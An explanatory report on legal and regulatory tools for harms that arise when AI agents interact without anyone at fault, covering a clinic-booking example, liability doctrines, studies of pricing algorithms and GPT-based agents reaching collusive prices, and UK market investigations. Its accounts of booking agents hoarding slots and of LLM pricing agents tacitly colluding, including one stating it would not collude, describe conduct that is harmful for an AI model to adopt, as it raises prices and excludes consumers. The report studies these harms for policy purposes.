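# Governance tools for harms that emerge from AI interactions without any culpable party

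## Harm with no one at fault, and why ordinary liability misses it

An emergent multi-agent failure is a harm that several AI systems produce by reacting to one another and that none of them would produce alone. Each system can work as its owner intended, and every owner can obey the law, while the combined result leaves many people worse off. Courts have trouble with such harms because most claims for damages depend on someone having done wrong. Regulators have other tools. Competition authorities in some countries can change how a market works even when no firm has broken the law, stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too far, and EU law puts ongoing duties on the largest online platforms and AI developers because of the risks they pose. Lawmakers designed most of these tools for other problems.

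### A clinic with enough appointments

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as setting prices, trading or booking, with little human direction. An agent that acts for an individual consumer is a personal agent. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives the example of an agent that plans and books a holiday, and predicts that such agents will soon deal with other agents. For example, a clinic might offer 100 appointments on a day when 80 patients need one each, and every patient might use a personal agent to book. The clinic's terms let a patient hold two slots and cancel either for free. So each agent tries to hold two, planning to give one back in the last hour, when its user will know which time suits.

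The first 50 agents to reach the booking page take all 100 slots, and the other 30 patients get no appointment. In the last hour the agents release 50 slots, too late for anyone to make the trip, so the clinic sees 50 patients and half its appointments go unused. If each agent had booked only one slot, the clinic could have seen all 80 patients and had 20 slots left over.

No agent malfunctioned. A second slot is free for the user and protects against a meeting that overruns. If one of the 50 agents had held only one slot, the 51st patient would have got the other, and 29 patients would still have gone without. If two had done so, the 51st agent would have taken both spare slots. At least 59 of the 79 agents ahead of the last patient would have to settle for one slot for that patient to get in. No single user can arrange that, and agents aren't required to do it.

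The problem appears only when someone compares the number of booking agents with the number of slots, so inspecting one agent, however closely, would not reveal it. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, similarly define emergent behaviour as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its individual components. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, conclude that agents that each pass a safety test can still form an unsafe system.

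The example has no culpable party, meaning a person or firm that has breached a legal duty and that a court can hold responsible for the harm. It therefore requires a no-fault instrument, which is a legal power or duty that applies because of a market condition, a risk or a firm's importance, without a finding that anyone broke the law.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures among agents by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to reach it because their methods conflict. The researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on rules for letting emergency vehicles pass. One copy learned the American convention of pulling over to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Although each copy correctly followed the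 convention it had learned, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

Conflict, in the report's broad sense, arises between agents whose goals differ but overlap. It covers any outcome that someone could improve for at least one party without making the others worse off. One of the report's examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the others. The clinic is nearly the same case but does not quite fit the definition, because a one-slot rule would take a spare slot from each of the 50 lucky patients. It fits better if the patients judge the two arrangements before they know their places in the queue. Each then has a 50 in 80 chance (62.5%) of an appointment under the two-slot habit and is guaranteed one under the one-slot rule, and few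 would give up that guarantee for a spare slot.

The third type, collusion, is cooperation where the public wants competition, as when pricing algorithms keep prices high without any agreement between the sellers. It can happen without developers intending it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as agents get better at communicating, but they warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because such agents are also better at pursuing interests that conflict with the common good.

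These harms can occur without anyone breaking a rule. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) separates criminal and unlawful conduct by interacting agents from conduct that is merely "deviant". His example of deviant conduct is a pair of agents that distort prices in an online marketplace without clearly breaking the law.

### What a negligence claim would need

In England, a person with no contract to rely on will usually sue in negligence. In *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, written for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, Lavy, Munden and colleagues set out in July 2026 how existing law treats AI harms that nobody intended. They see no conceptual obstacle to applying negligence to AI. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, explains that a claimant must show that the defendant owed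 a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused foreseeable harm by doing so. Any one of the 30 patients would have difficulty proving each of these.

The first question is who owed the 30 patients a duty of care. The 50 users have no general duty to leave appointments for strangers, just as someone who arrives early has no duty to the people behind her in a queue. A firm that makes booking agents owes care mainly to its own customers. The clinic is the most likely defendant, because hospitals owe their patients a duty that they cannot pass on to a supplier. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), a party with such a duty is likely to be liable for AI harm that it had to guard against, even if it was not careless in using the AI. But that duty protects people whose treatment the hospital has taken on, and it had not taken on the treatment of these 30 patients.

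Breach is the hardest step. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that a court would consider how the defendant chose and tested the system, and whether using AI was reasonable at all, using industry guidance as a benchmark. Holding two slots under terms that allow two is reasonable on any of these measures. Mandagere adds that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail.

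English law has ways round part of the difficulty with causation. The ordinary test asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's breach. Setting breach aside, the 51st patient could satisfy the "but for" part against any one of the 50 users, since a single released slot would have gone to her, but the other 29 patients could not satisfy it against any of them. For such cases the courts have the doctrine of material contribution, under which each of several wrongdoers can be liable for a harm that none can be shown to have caused alone. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) retells the taskforce's illustration, in which two waste plants, one with a human staff and one run by an AI system, discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution past a threshold.

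The clinic case resembles the river case, including the threshold, but in the river case both plants were negligent. Mandagere states explicitly that material contribution applies only where there are multiple wrongdoers. The other well-known exception comes from *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, a House of Lords case on asbestos disease, where it was enough that the defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. Both doctrines relax the proof of causation but still require a breach.

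The last thing a claimant must prove is damage. A missed appointment mostly causes delay and annoyance, and negligence law awards little or nothing for these. A patient whose illness got worse has suffered real injury, but she must show that the missed appointment caused the decline. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords refused damages to a cancer patient who could prove only that a late diagnosis had reduced his chance of a cure.

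Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, offer a formula that makes the problem plain. They measure a party's causal contribution, κ, as a difference between two probabilities:

κ = Pr(harm, given what happened) − Pr(harm, had this party's decisions been taken out)

A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and is zero otherwise. The rest falls to an "institutional layer", the bodies that could have closed the gap through standards, monitoring or compensation but did not. For the 80th patient at the clinic, κ is zero for every other user, because removing any one of them would change nothing for her. If users are the only parties counted, the institutions bear all the responsibility. The result changes when a single developer's decisions govern many of the agents.

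### Strict liability, joint liability and compensation funds

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products, so they must pay for the harm these cause even if they were careful. Whittaker notes that the Act covers AI inside physical goods but probably not pure software, a limit the Law Commission plans to review. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive does count software as a product. Including software would not help the 30 patients, though, because a claimant must still identify a defective product and the firm behind it, and none of the booking agents was defective.

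American law has a similar difficulty with products that contain other firms' parts. Anita Srinivasan, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, writes that the rules on component parts assume a fixed assembly, but an AI agent may select other agents while running. A court would have to decide whether the first agent's developer "assembled" a combination it never specified.

Joint and several liability addresses a different problem, how to divide a loss among several defendants. The victim can collect the whole sum from any one of them, who can then seek contributions from the others. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) proposes this rule for indivisible harms from generative AI. The proposal covers parties who deployed or used a system "without reasonable care", so it assumes carelessness, which is missing in the clinic case. Even where several parties were careless,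 Srinivasan argues, the claimant needs a record of which instructions and data passed between the agents at each handoff, and most systems keep none. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant from pleading that the AI caused the harm on its own, but the claimant must still prove a breach.

Compensation funds go furthest, since they pay without any defendant. The United States runs one for vaccine injuries. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) reports that roughly 60% of its awards are settlements, reached without an official ruling on whether the vaccine was to blame, and treats such pooled schemes as a complement to fault-based liability. A clinic fund could pay the 30 patients within days. On the next booking day, however, 50 agents would again take 100 slots, because the payment does not change how the agents book or what the clinic allows. A fund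 could alter behaviour if its levy fell on each second slot, but the levy would cause that change rather than the payments, and somebody would need the power to impose it.

### Blameless, untraceable or too thinly spread

Three different situations look the same to victims, who have suffered a loss and have nobody to sue. In the clinic as described, no one is at fault. Even a perfect log of who held which slot, to the second, would show only lawful actions.

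Suppose instead that one developer ships a faulty update, its agents each grab ten slots under false names, and the booking system does not record which agent made which booking. Someone is now at fault, but the evidence is missing. The right remedy is better records, and Srinivasan proposes mandatory logs of every handoff and a verifiable identity for each agent. Under a principle Mandagere describes, courts can also help by treating the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach caused the gap in proof, for example because a developer failed to record inputs it should have recorded.

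Or suppose that the clinic's terms require patients to release a spare slot the evening before, and 50 users each forget. All 50 are in breach and can be identified from the log. If each of the 30 excluded patients lost £100, the total is £3,000, or £60 per user, and nobody would hire a lawyer over that. A late-cancellation fee would deal with the forgetful patients better than a lawsuit. Philosophers discuss a related difficulty as the "problem of many hands", and *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified audits of AI agents, traces the present debate about responsibility for AI to that problem. Climate litigation faces its own version, and Holt (2026) writes in *Material contribution* that the tests of causation in tort do not naturally fit climate harms.

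Reid and colleagues draw a similar line between an incomplete record and what they call "diffuse causation", in which many individually reasonable actions add up to a failure. The distinction matters in practice because logging solves only the case of the faulty update, though much current writing on AI agents treats it as a general solution.

### The case that someone is nearly always negligent

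Many lawyers would object to the clinic example. Matthew Lavy, who led the taskforce's drafting, told the Law Gazette that in practice there is always a user who decided to deploy the AI, and that this decision is usually the cause of the harm. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add that under American law a person who delegates to an agent can be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a platform which lets agents interact without limits has made a design choice, which can be judged by the same standard of care as any other.

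This argument is strong where the interaction is known, one party can easily prevent it, and that party owes a duty to the people who lose out. The restaurant example has been in print since February 2025, so a developer of booking agents can hardly claim to be surprised by double-booking. Market share also matters. If one developer's product runs 60 of the 80 agents and each of those holds only one slot, they use 60 slots, the other 20 agents use 40, and every patient gets in. That developer's design decision is therefore a "but for" cause of the whole shortage. The clinic's position also changes after one bad day. It then knows what the agents do and could easily set a cap of one slot per patient, so leaving its terms unchanged for another month begins to look careless.

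The argument is weaker when control is spread across many developers. If a developer with 8 of the 80 agents limited them to one slot each, it would free eight slots, and the next four agents would take two each. The developer would be making its product worse than its rivals' to help four strangers, and a court that measures care by industry practice is unlikely to require that. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that the general foreseeability of harm may establish that some duty exists but does not settle how to divide fault among several parties. Lavy himself acknowledged a possible gap where harm follows a reasonable deployment. The counter-view therefore probably resolves many of the supposed gaps, chiefly repeated failures on a platform that someone runs, but not first occurrences or failures spread over many developers with no one in charge of the whole.

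### Six questions for any no-fault instrument

Governance tools that do not require a culpable party differ widely, and six questions cover the differences that matter for failures among AI agents.

1. What triggers it? Something has to stand in for wrongdoing, such as a price that moves past a limit, a market that works badly or a firm above a certain size.
2. Whom does it bind? At the clinic a useful order could go to the clinic, the developers or the patients, and an order to one small developer would achieve little.
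3. What evidence does it need? An authority may have to prove harm that has already happened, or only a risk of it, and it may or may not have the power to demand the logs.
4. How fast does it act? The clinic's slots go in minutes and lapse within the day, so a slow procedure can only change later days.
5. What can it order? Powers range from a request for information to a halt or a compulsory change of design, such as a one-slot cap.
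6. Who reviews it? The parties under the order have done nothing wrong, which gives them a fair claim to an appeal and to a later check on whether the order still does any good.

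## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

Many sellers now let software set their prices. In simulated markets, these programs often settle on prices well above the competitive level, even though no seller asked for this and the programs exchange no messages. Economists usually attribute the high prices to tacit coordination, in which rivals keep prices up by anticipating each other's reactions, without agreement or contact. They have studied this problem more closely than any other harm that algorithms cause by reacting to one another.

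### Why a seller might not cut its price

Suppose two websites sell similar hiking maps as downloads, which cost nothing to supply. Each sells 12 copies a day, minus two for every pound of its own price, plus one for every pound of its rival's. If each site picks the most profitable price given what the other charges, each will charge £4, sell eight copies and earn £32 a day. A single owner of both sites would charge £6 and earn £36 a day from each.

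If both sites charge £6, either could cut its price to £4.50 for a day, sell nine copies and earn £40.50, which is £4.50 more than it earns at £6. If the other site then drops to £4 for two days, the first can do no better than match it. It earns £32 on each of those days, £8 less in total than if it had left its price alone. A seller that expects this reaction will stay at £6, even if the two owners never speak.

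### The experiment with learning algorithms

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing software can learn by trial and error to raise prices without an agreement. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation. In the main set-up, two identical sellers both used such a program. Each unit cost 1 to supply, competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged about 1.93. The programs chose among 15 prices covering roughly that range. They started with no knowledge of demand, and nobody instructed them to cooperate.

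Each round had four steps.

1. The program looked up the two prices from the previous round. With 15 prices each, there are 225 possible pairs.
2. It either charged the price with the highest estimated value for that pair or picked a price at random. At first every choice was random, and random choices became rarer over time.
3. Both sellers earned their profit for the round.
4. The program revised the one estimate it had just used:

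new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. If α is 0.15, an old estimate of 100 and new evidence of 120 give a new estimate of 103. A session ended once neither program's preferred prices had changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings.

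They measured the outcome by the profit gain, Δ:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Zero means full competition and one means a perfect cartel. If the two map sites each earned £35.40 a day, Δ would be (35.40 − 32) / (36 − 32), or 85%. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average profit gain lay between 70% and 90%. For one representative combination, the researchers then varied the market:

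| Market | Average profit gain |
| --- | --- |
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Two sellers, one with half the other's costs | 76% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | under 60% |
| Two sellers whose programs give little weight to future profit (δ = 0.35) | 16% |

The last row of the table is evidence that the high prices were not just a result of the programs learning badly. Retaliation should not deter programs that give little weight to future profits, and these programs priced almost competitively. As a more direct check, the researchers let the programs settle and then forced one of them to cut its price for a single round. Where both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut left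 the program that made it worse off. The same pattern of punishment and return keeps the map sites at £6.

### Slow learning and language models

The programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle at typical settings, which is about eight years with a new price every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its software in a simulation first. When they tested the second idea by pairing trained programs with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each program had mostly learned to coordinate with one particular rival. But the gain recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

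Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, need no such training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a market with the same costs and demand. In each round, each agent received its instructions, recent prices, its own sales and its notes from the previous round, then wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions, in everyday language, were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or retaliation. The agents were not told that their rival was a computer.

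Within 300 rounds the agents had reached prices above the competitive level. That takes ten months if they set prices once a day, or about a day if they set them every five minutes. The wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents told not to do anything that would undermine profitability earned close to monopoly profits. Agents told that pricing below a competitor usually sells more set lower prices, though still above the competitive level. Adding that early profit is better than late profit, which ought to make retaliation less of a deterrent, had almost no effect.

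To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by about as much. The notes therefore have a modest effect on prices, but nobody knows what in the models' training produces the aversion to price wars.

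In February 2026 the same team repeated the higher-priced version with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and found an average price of 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several goods to sell and divided the market between them.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies pit identical or nearly identical agents against each other in highly stylised markets, while real sellers differ. Fish and colleagues tested a limited difference between sellers by giving the two agents different instructions. Both prices stayed above the competitive level, but the agent with the reminder about undercutting charged less and earned more. Sellers may therefore be drawn to instructions that lead to lower prices, so the near-monopoly results are probably the least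 reliable guide to real markets. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI for pricing, but too recently for large-scale public data to be available.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides field evidence on an older kind of pricing software. It studied German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to a public database. The software became widely available to them in 2017, but no record shows which stations bought it.

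The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software from their pricing behaviour. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two of the researchers, explains that the team looked for sudden changes in four things: how often a station changed its price in a day, how fast it reacted to competitors, how strongly it responded to the oil price, and how strongly it responded to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed most sharply within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting the software.

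A station might buy software because its local market is changing anyway, which would distort a simple comparison of margins. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, which depends more on decisions at headquarters than on local conditions.

Adopting pricing algorithms raised fuel stations' margins by roughly 15% on average, but not at stations with no local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none had. An MSI (2024) notice for a talk by Ershov gives the last figure as 30%, so the increase is more certain than its size. These percentages apply to the margin, not the pump price, so a 40% increase on a margin of 8 cents a litre is about 3 cents.

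The comparison with isolated stations is the most persuasive part of the study, because software that only forecast demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. Clark and Ershov add that adopters in fully automated markets became more likely to match a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price increase. They know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software firm behaved anti-competitively.

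The study cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one firm, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. If competitors mostly shared a supplier, the supplier's design may explain part of the effect, and investigators could question that supplier. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of petrol stations' software.

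### High prices from speed alone

Prices can also rise without any threat of retaliation. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices of over-the-counter medicines at five large online retailers. Some retailers changed prices several times an hour and others once a week. In the paper's model, such a difference can push prices up even when every firm is competing.

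Suppose one of the map sites sets its price once a week, and the other runs software that responds within the hour with whatever price earns it the most. The slow site's owner knows that if the slow site charges more, the fast site will charge a little more too, so the slow site will lose fewer customers than it otherwise would. The slow site's best price is now £4.29, and the fast site's best response is £4.07. Daily earnings rise from £32 each to £32.14 for the slow site and £33.15 for the fast one. Customers pay more, and neither site has punished anyone or passed up a profitable sale.

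The effect in this example is small, with an average profit gain of about 16%, but it can be much larger. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* also shows that if all firms use fast automated pricing, they can sustain collusive prices without traditional collusive strategies. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) describes another route, in which firms use algorithms to predict what each customer will pay. Consumers are worse off when the firms' predictions agree more closely. As customers become more sensitive to price, firms have more incentive to accept less accurate predictions in return for coordination.

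It is therefore risky to infer coordination from high prices. Whether coordination caused the high prices hardly matters to consumers, but it is very important for applying any law against collusion.

### Why cartel law stops short

In the UK, the Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 covers agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union does the same for the EU, and section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. A concerted practice requires less than an agreement, since rivals need only knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, for example when one tells another what it plans to charge. But they must have had some contact, directly or through a third party.

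Firms may lawfully watch a rival's public prices and react to them. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Suiker Unie* (1975) that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. In *Wood Pulp* (1993) it added that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. The programs in the 2020 experiment only react to prices, and Calvano and colleagues observe that they "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". Clark and Ershov conclude that in most countries a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition statute.

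There are good reasons for this rule. High prices can have many causes, and nobody can inspect the pricing rule in a manager's head. It is also unclear what a court would order. It could tell two cartel members to stop meeting, but the owners of the map sites have never met. An order to charge £4 would be price control, and an order to ignore the other site's likely reaction would require the owner to set her price as if she didn't know about it.

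Intent is no easier to find. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not. A careful merchant could ask the same question, believe the answer and still end up with coordinated prices. Daniel Glad, a senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned firms in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance". That is sensible advice for firms to know their own software, but a prosecutor would still have to prove an agreement.

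### Shared software and shared data

The legal position changes when competitors use the same intermediary. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, where the hub is a supplier and the spokes are rivals who each deal with it. In the United States, tenants brought more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They claimed that the landlords had used the software to coordinate rents. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle a separate Justice Department case and to limit its use of landlords' private data.

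A federal judge dismissed a similar claim against Las Vegas hotels in 2024, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2025. Using the same software as a competitor is not enough to support such a claim, and the customers had not shown that the hotels pooled confidential information through the software or had to follow its recommendations.

On 24 February 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation under the Chapter I prohibition into Hilton, IHG, Marriott and the data company CoStar. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) describes the suspected conduct as sharing competitively sensitive information through a data provider. The investigation concerns STR, CoStar's hotel analytics service. The CMA has so far made no finding and says that nobody should assume the law was broken.

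In all these cases, an investigator can ask what each firm sent to the hub, what it got back, and whether it knew its competitors were doing the same. If the answers are incriminating enough, there is a culpable party. But if two petrol stations buy their software separately and use a public price database, the same questions won't reveal a culpable party.

### Proposals to make the algorithm unlawful

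Some economists would close the gap by creating a new kind of fault. In 2018 Joseph Harrington of the University of Pennsylvania proposed making it illegal for firms to use pricing algorithms that contain collusive rules, whether or not the firms ever communicated. A collusive rule might reward a competitor for high prices and punish it for low ones. In *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari, Harrington and colleagues called on computer scientists, economists and lawyers to make the idea workable.

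The main argument for the ban is that an authority can test software directly, but not a manager. It can demand the program, feed it a simulated price cut and watch the response, much as the researchers did in the 2020 experiment. Calvano and colleagues think this could reduce the risk of condemning innocent firms. That risk is a large part of the case for tolerating tacit coordination among people.

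But it is difficult to say which responses to ban. A quick price cut in response to a rival's may be a punishment or normal competition, and the German adopters' behaviour is consistent with both. Language models make the task harder because they contain no written pricing rule, and a few words in their instructions can change the price a lot. More fundamentally, the experiment with new partners suggests that coordination may depend mostly on the particular pair of programs, in which case an examiner who tests one of them against a standard opponent may find nothing wrong.

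In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang propose an audit that uses the data a seller's algorithm collects and does not require anyone to interpret the code. For each price the seller used, the auditor estimates how much more the seller would have earned from the best alternative, given the market conditions at the time. This difference is the seller's regret, and a seller with low regret passes the audit.

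If both map sites charge £6, each could have earned £40.50 a day by charging £4.50, so each has a regret of £4.50 a day and fails the audit. If both charge £4, neither could have earned more at another price, so both pass. The audit separates coordinated from competitive prices without searching for messages or motives. Unlike a laboratory test, it examines the seller's conduct against its real competitors.

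The audit works less well when the sites differ in speed. The fast site has no regret, because it always responds with its most profitable price. The slow site could have earned about 14 pence more a day, which is well within any practical margin of error. Both would pass while customers paid more than the competitive price. The audit would also fail the sites charging £6 for not starting a price war, even though each is acting sensibly given how the other would react. A legislature could require sellers to start a price war in that position, but it would need to explain to small sellers with off-the-shelf software how to comply.

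*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) argues that governments should regulate when and how firms set prices, because antitrust law cannot solve a harm that can arise without collusion. If both map sites had to post their prices at the same moment once a day, neither would have an advantage in speed, and the one-day calculation would again lead to £4. This rule would do less against learned coordination, because the programs in the 2020 experiment already set their prices simultaneously. It would also need an authority with the power to bind sellers who have done nothing wrong. For tacit coordination, the CMA can already impose remedies of this kind after a market investigation, which does not require a breach of the law.

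## UK market investigations: the legal test, the procedure and the powers

Part 4 of the Enterprise Act 2002 lets the CMA investigate a whole market and change how it works. In guidance of 3 February 2026, the CMA (2026) explains how it applies the Act.

The investigation is the strongest of the CMA's three tools for examining markets. In a market review, the CMA relies on evidence that firms provide voluntarily. In a market study, it can compel firms to answer but cannot impose changes on them; it can only advise, recommend, accept promises or move on to an investigation. A current market study of private dentistry, opened in March 2026, illustrates what the CMA looks for. Cardell (2026), in *Update on the CMA's private dentistry market study*, calls the problems found so far "systemic": patients can't make well-informed choices, some regions are short of staff, commercial incentives may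 not serve patients, and regulation risks being both burdensome and partly ineffective. None of these is an allegation that a dentist broke the law.

### Who can start an investigation

An investigation begins with a reference, a formal decision to send a market to an inquiry group. The CMA can make one if it has reasonable grounds for suspecting that some feature of a UK market prevents, restricts or distorts competition. It doesn't have to carry out a study first.

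Eight sector regulators, including the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom for communications and Ofgem for energy, can also refer markets in their own fields, and the CMA must then investigate. None of the eight covers health care, so a reference about clinic bookings would normally have to come from the CMA itself. Ministers have a reserve power to refer a market if they are not satisfied with a CMA decision not to refer it.

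Even when the CMA suspects a problem, in practice it makes a reference only if no other power would deal with the problem better, the firms have not offered adequate binding promises, the problem is large enough, and there is a reasonable chance of finding a workable remedy. The problem with the two map websites that keep their prices at £6 would be too small, since together they take £72 a day. The same behaviour among petrol stations or hotels could easily be large enough.

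The CMA can also make a cross-market reference, which covers one practice in several markets. If hotels, petrol stations and online shops all used similar pricing software, a single reference could cover all three. But such a reference can rest only on how firms or customers behave, not on the structure of the markets.

### What counts as a feature

The Act recognises three kinds of feature. The first is the structure of the market, such as a small number of sellers, high barriers to entry or the effect of government regulation. The second is the conduct of anyone who buys or sells in the market. The third is the conduct of their customers, such as a habit of not shopping around.

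Conduct includes a failure to act, intentional or not, and "any other unintentional conduct". If a merchant's AI pricing agent coordinates with a rival's against her wishes, her use of it is still conduct, and the CMA does not have to show that she expected the result.

According to a footnote in the CMA's guidance, high prices and profits are not features, though they may be evidence that a market is working badly. An inquiry group therefore could not find against the map market on the basis of the £6 price alone. It would have to identify what keeps the price there, perhaps that there are only two sellers, that each can see the other's price at once, and that each uses software that responds to any price cut. It would not have to explain how the software works.

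### The adverse effect on competition

The inquiry group must decide whether any feature of the market, alone or with others, "prevents, restricts or distorts competition". If the group finds this more likely than not, there is an adverse effect on competition, and the CMA can impose remedies. A potential effect is enough, so the group need not wait until customers have paid more.

To judge the effect, the group compares the market with how it might look without the feature. The CMA calls this benchmark a well-functioning market, which need not be perfectly competitive. The group also asks whether the feature benefits competition enough to offset the harm. The benefits must increase rivalry, be unlikely to arise without the feature, and reach consumers in the UK. Sellers that use pricing software would have a serious argument for such benefits, because the CMA accepts that pricing algorithms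 can also lead to more intense competition, lower costs or easier entry.

In paragraph 4.40 of its guidance, the CMA writes that, even without explicit coordination, "a coordinated outcome may grow out of repeated interaction between algorithms". In paragraph 4.43 it adds that it can investigate whether and why such an outcome exists without establishing that the firms reached a common understanding. A market investigation therefore does not need proof of an agreement or concerted practice, which a cartel case requires and which is missing when pricing programs act independently.

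The CMA still has to show that coordination is plausible in the market. Paragraph 4.45 sets out three conditions, which the map sites can illustrate.

1. The firms can reach a coordinated outcome. If they have no agreement, each must know enough about the other's actions, and be able to anticipate its reactions, to find a price that suits both. This is easier when the firms are few and similar, as the map sites are.
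2. Each firm gains by sticking to it. The map sites meet this condition, because retaliation costs a price-cutter more than the cut earns. Software makes it easier to meet. If the rival's program responds within an hour instead of a day, the gain from the cut shrinks from £4.50 to about 19 pence.
3. Outsiders cannot undermine it. Downloads cost nothing to supply, so a third site could open and charge £4. A case against the map sites would probably be weakest here. Petrol stations are less exposed, because a newcomer needs land and planning permission.

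The test can also cover prices that stay high without coordination, as when one seller's software reacts faster than its rival's. In the CMA's view, several firms can hold market power while acting independently, though it acknowledges that this is sometimes hard to distinguish from tacit coordination. Both the fast map site and the slow one would pass an audit of regret, but an inquiry group could still find that the difference in speed harms competition. The effect would have to be large enough to justify the trouble, and 29 pence on a £4 map might not be.

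### Evidence from people, documents and software

In a study or an investigation, the CMA can order a person to give evidence or produce documents, and can order a business to supply estimates, forecasts and other information in a set form. It can fine those who refuse without a reasonable excuse, and giving it false or misleading information is a criminal offence.

These powers cover much of what an investigator of AI agents would want. A language-model agent's written instructions and the notes it keeps from one round to the next are documents, and price and sales logs are business information. Since the CMA can question every seller in the market, it can compare their logs, which no single seller or customer could do.

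The CMA cannot obtain logs that nobody kept. These powers also do not expressly allow it to make a firm run its software under test conditions, and past records may contain nothing like the forced price cut that revealed retaliation in the laboratory. A separate law, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, already allows the CMA to require demonstrations and tests from the largest digital firms. In January 2026 the UK government's consultation *Refining our competition regime* proposed stronger powers to investigate algorithms in all of the CMA's competition and consumer work.

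### From reference to final order

People from outside the CMA's management take the main decisions. The business department appoints panel members, currently 28, for eight years each, based on their experience in economics, law, finance and industry. For each investigation, the panel's chair picks an inquiry group, usually of three or four members. The CMA's Board may send the group an advisory steer about what to examine, but the group must make the statutory decisions independently.

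The group publishes a timetable and a list of the issues it will explore. Staff gather evidence, and the group then drops the lines of inquiry that look weak. It next publishes an interim report with its provisional findings and, if these are adverse, usually a provisional choice of remedies. The parties have at least 21 days to reply in writing and can argue their case at hearings. The group makes its final decisions on the findings and remedies in its final report. The CMA then implements the remedies by accepting binding undertakings from the firms or making an order.

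The law sets a maximum time for each stage.

| Stage | Normal limit | Possible extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Market study | 12 months | none |
| Market investigation | 18 months | 6 months |
| Putting remedies in place | 6 months | 4 months |
| Total | 36 months | 10 months |

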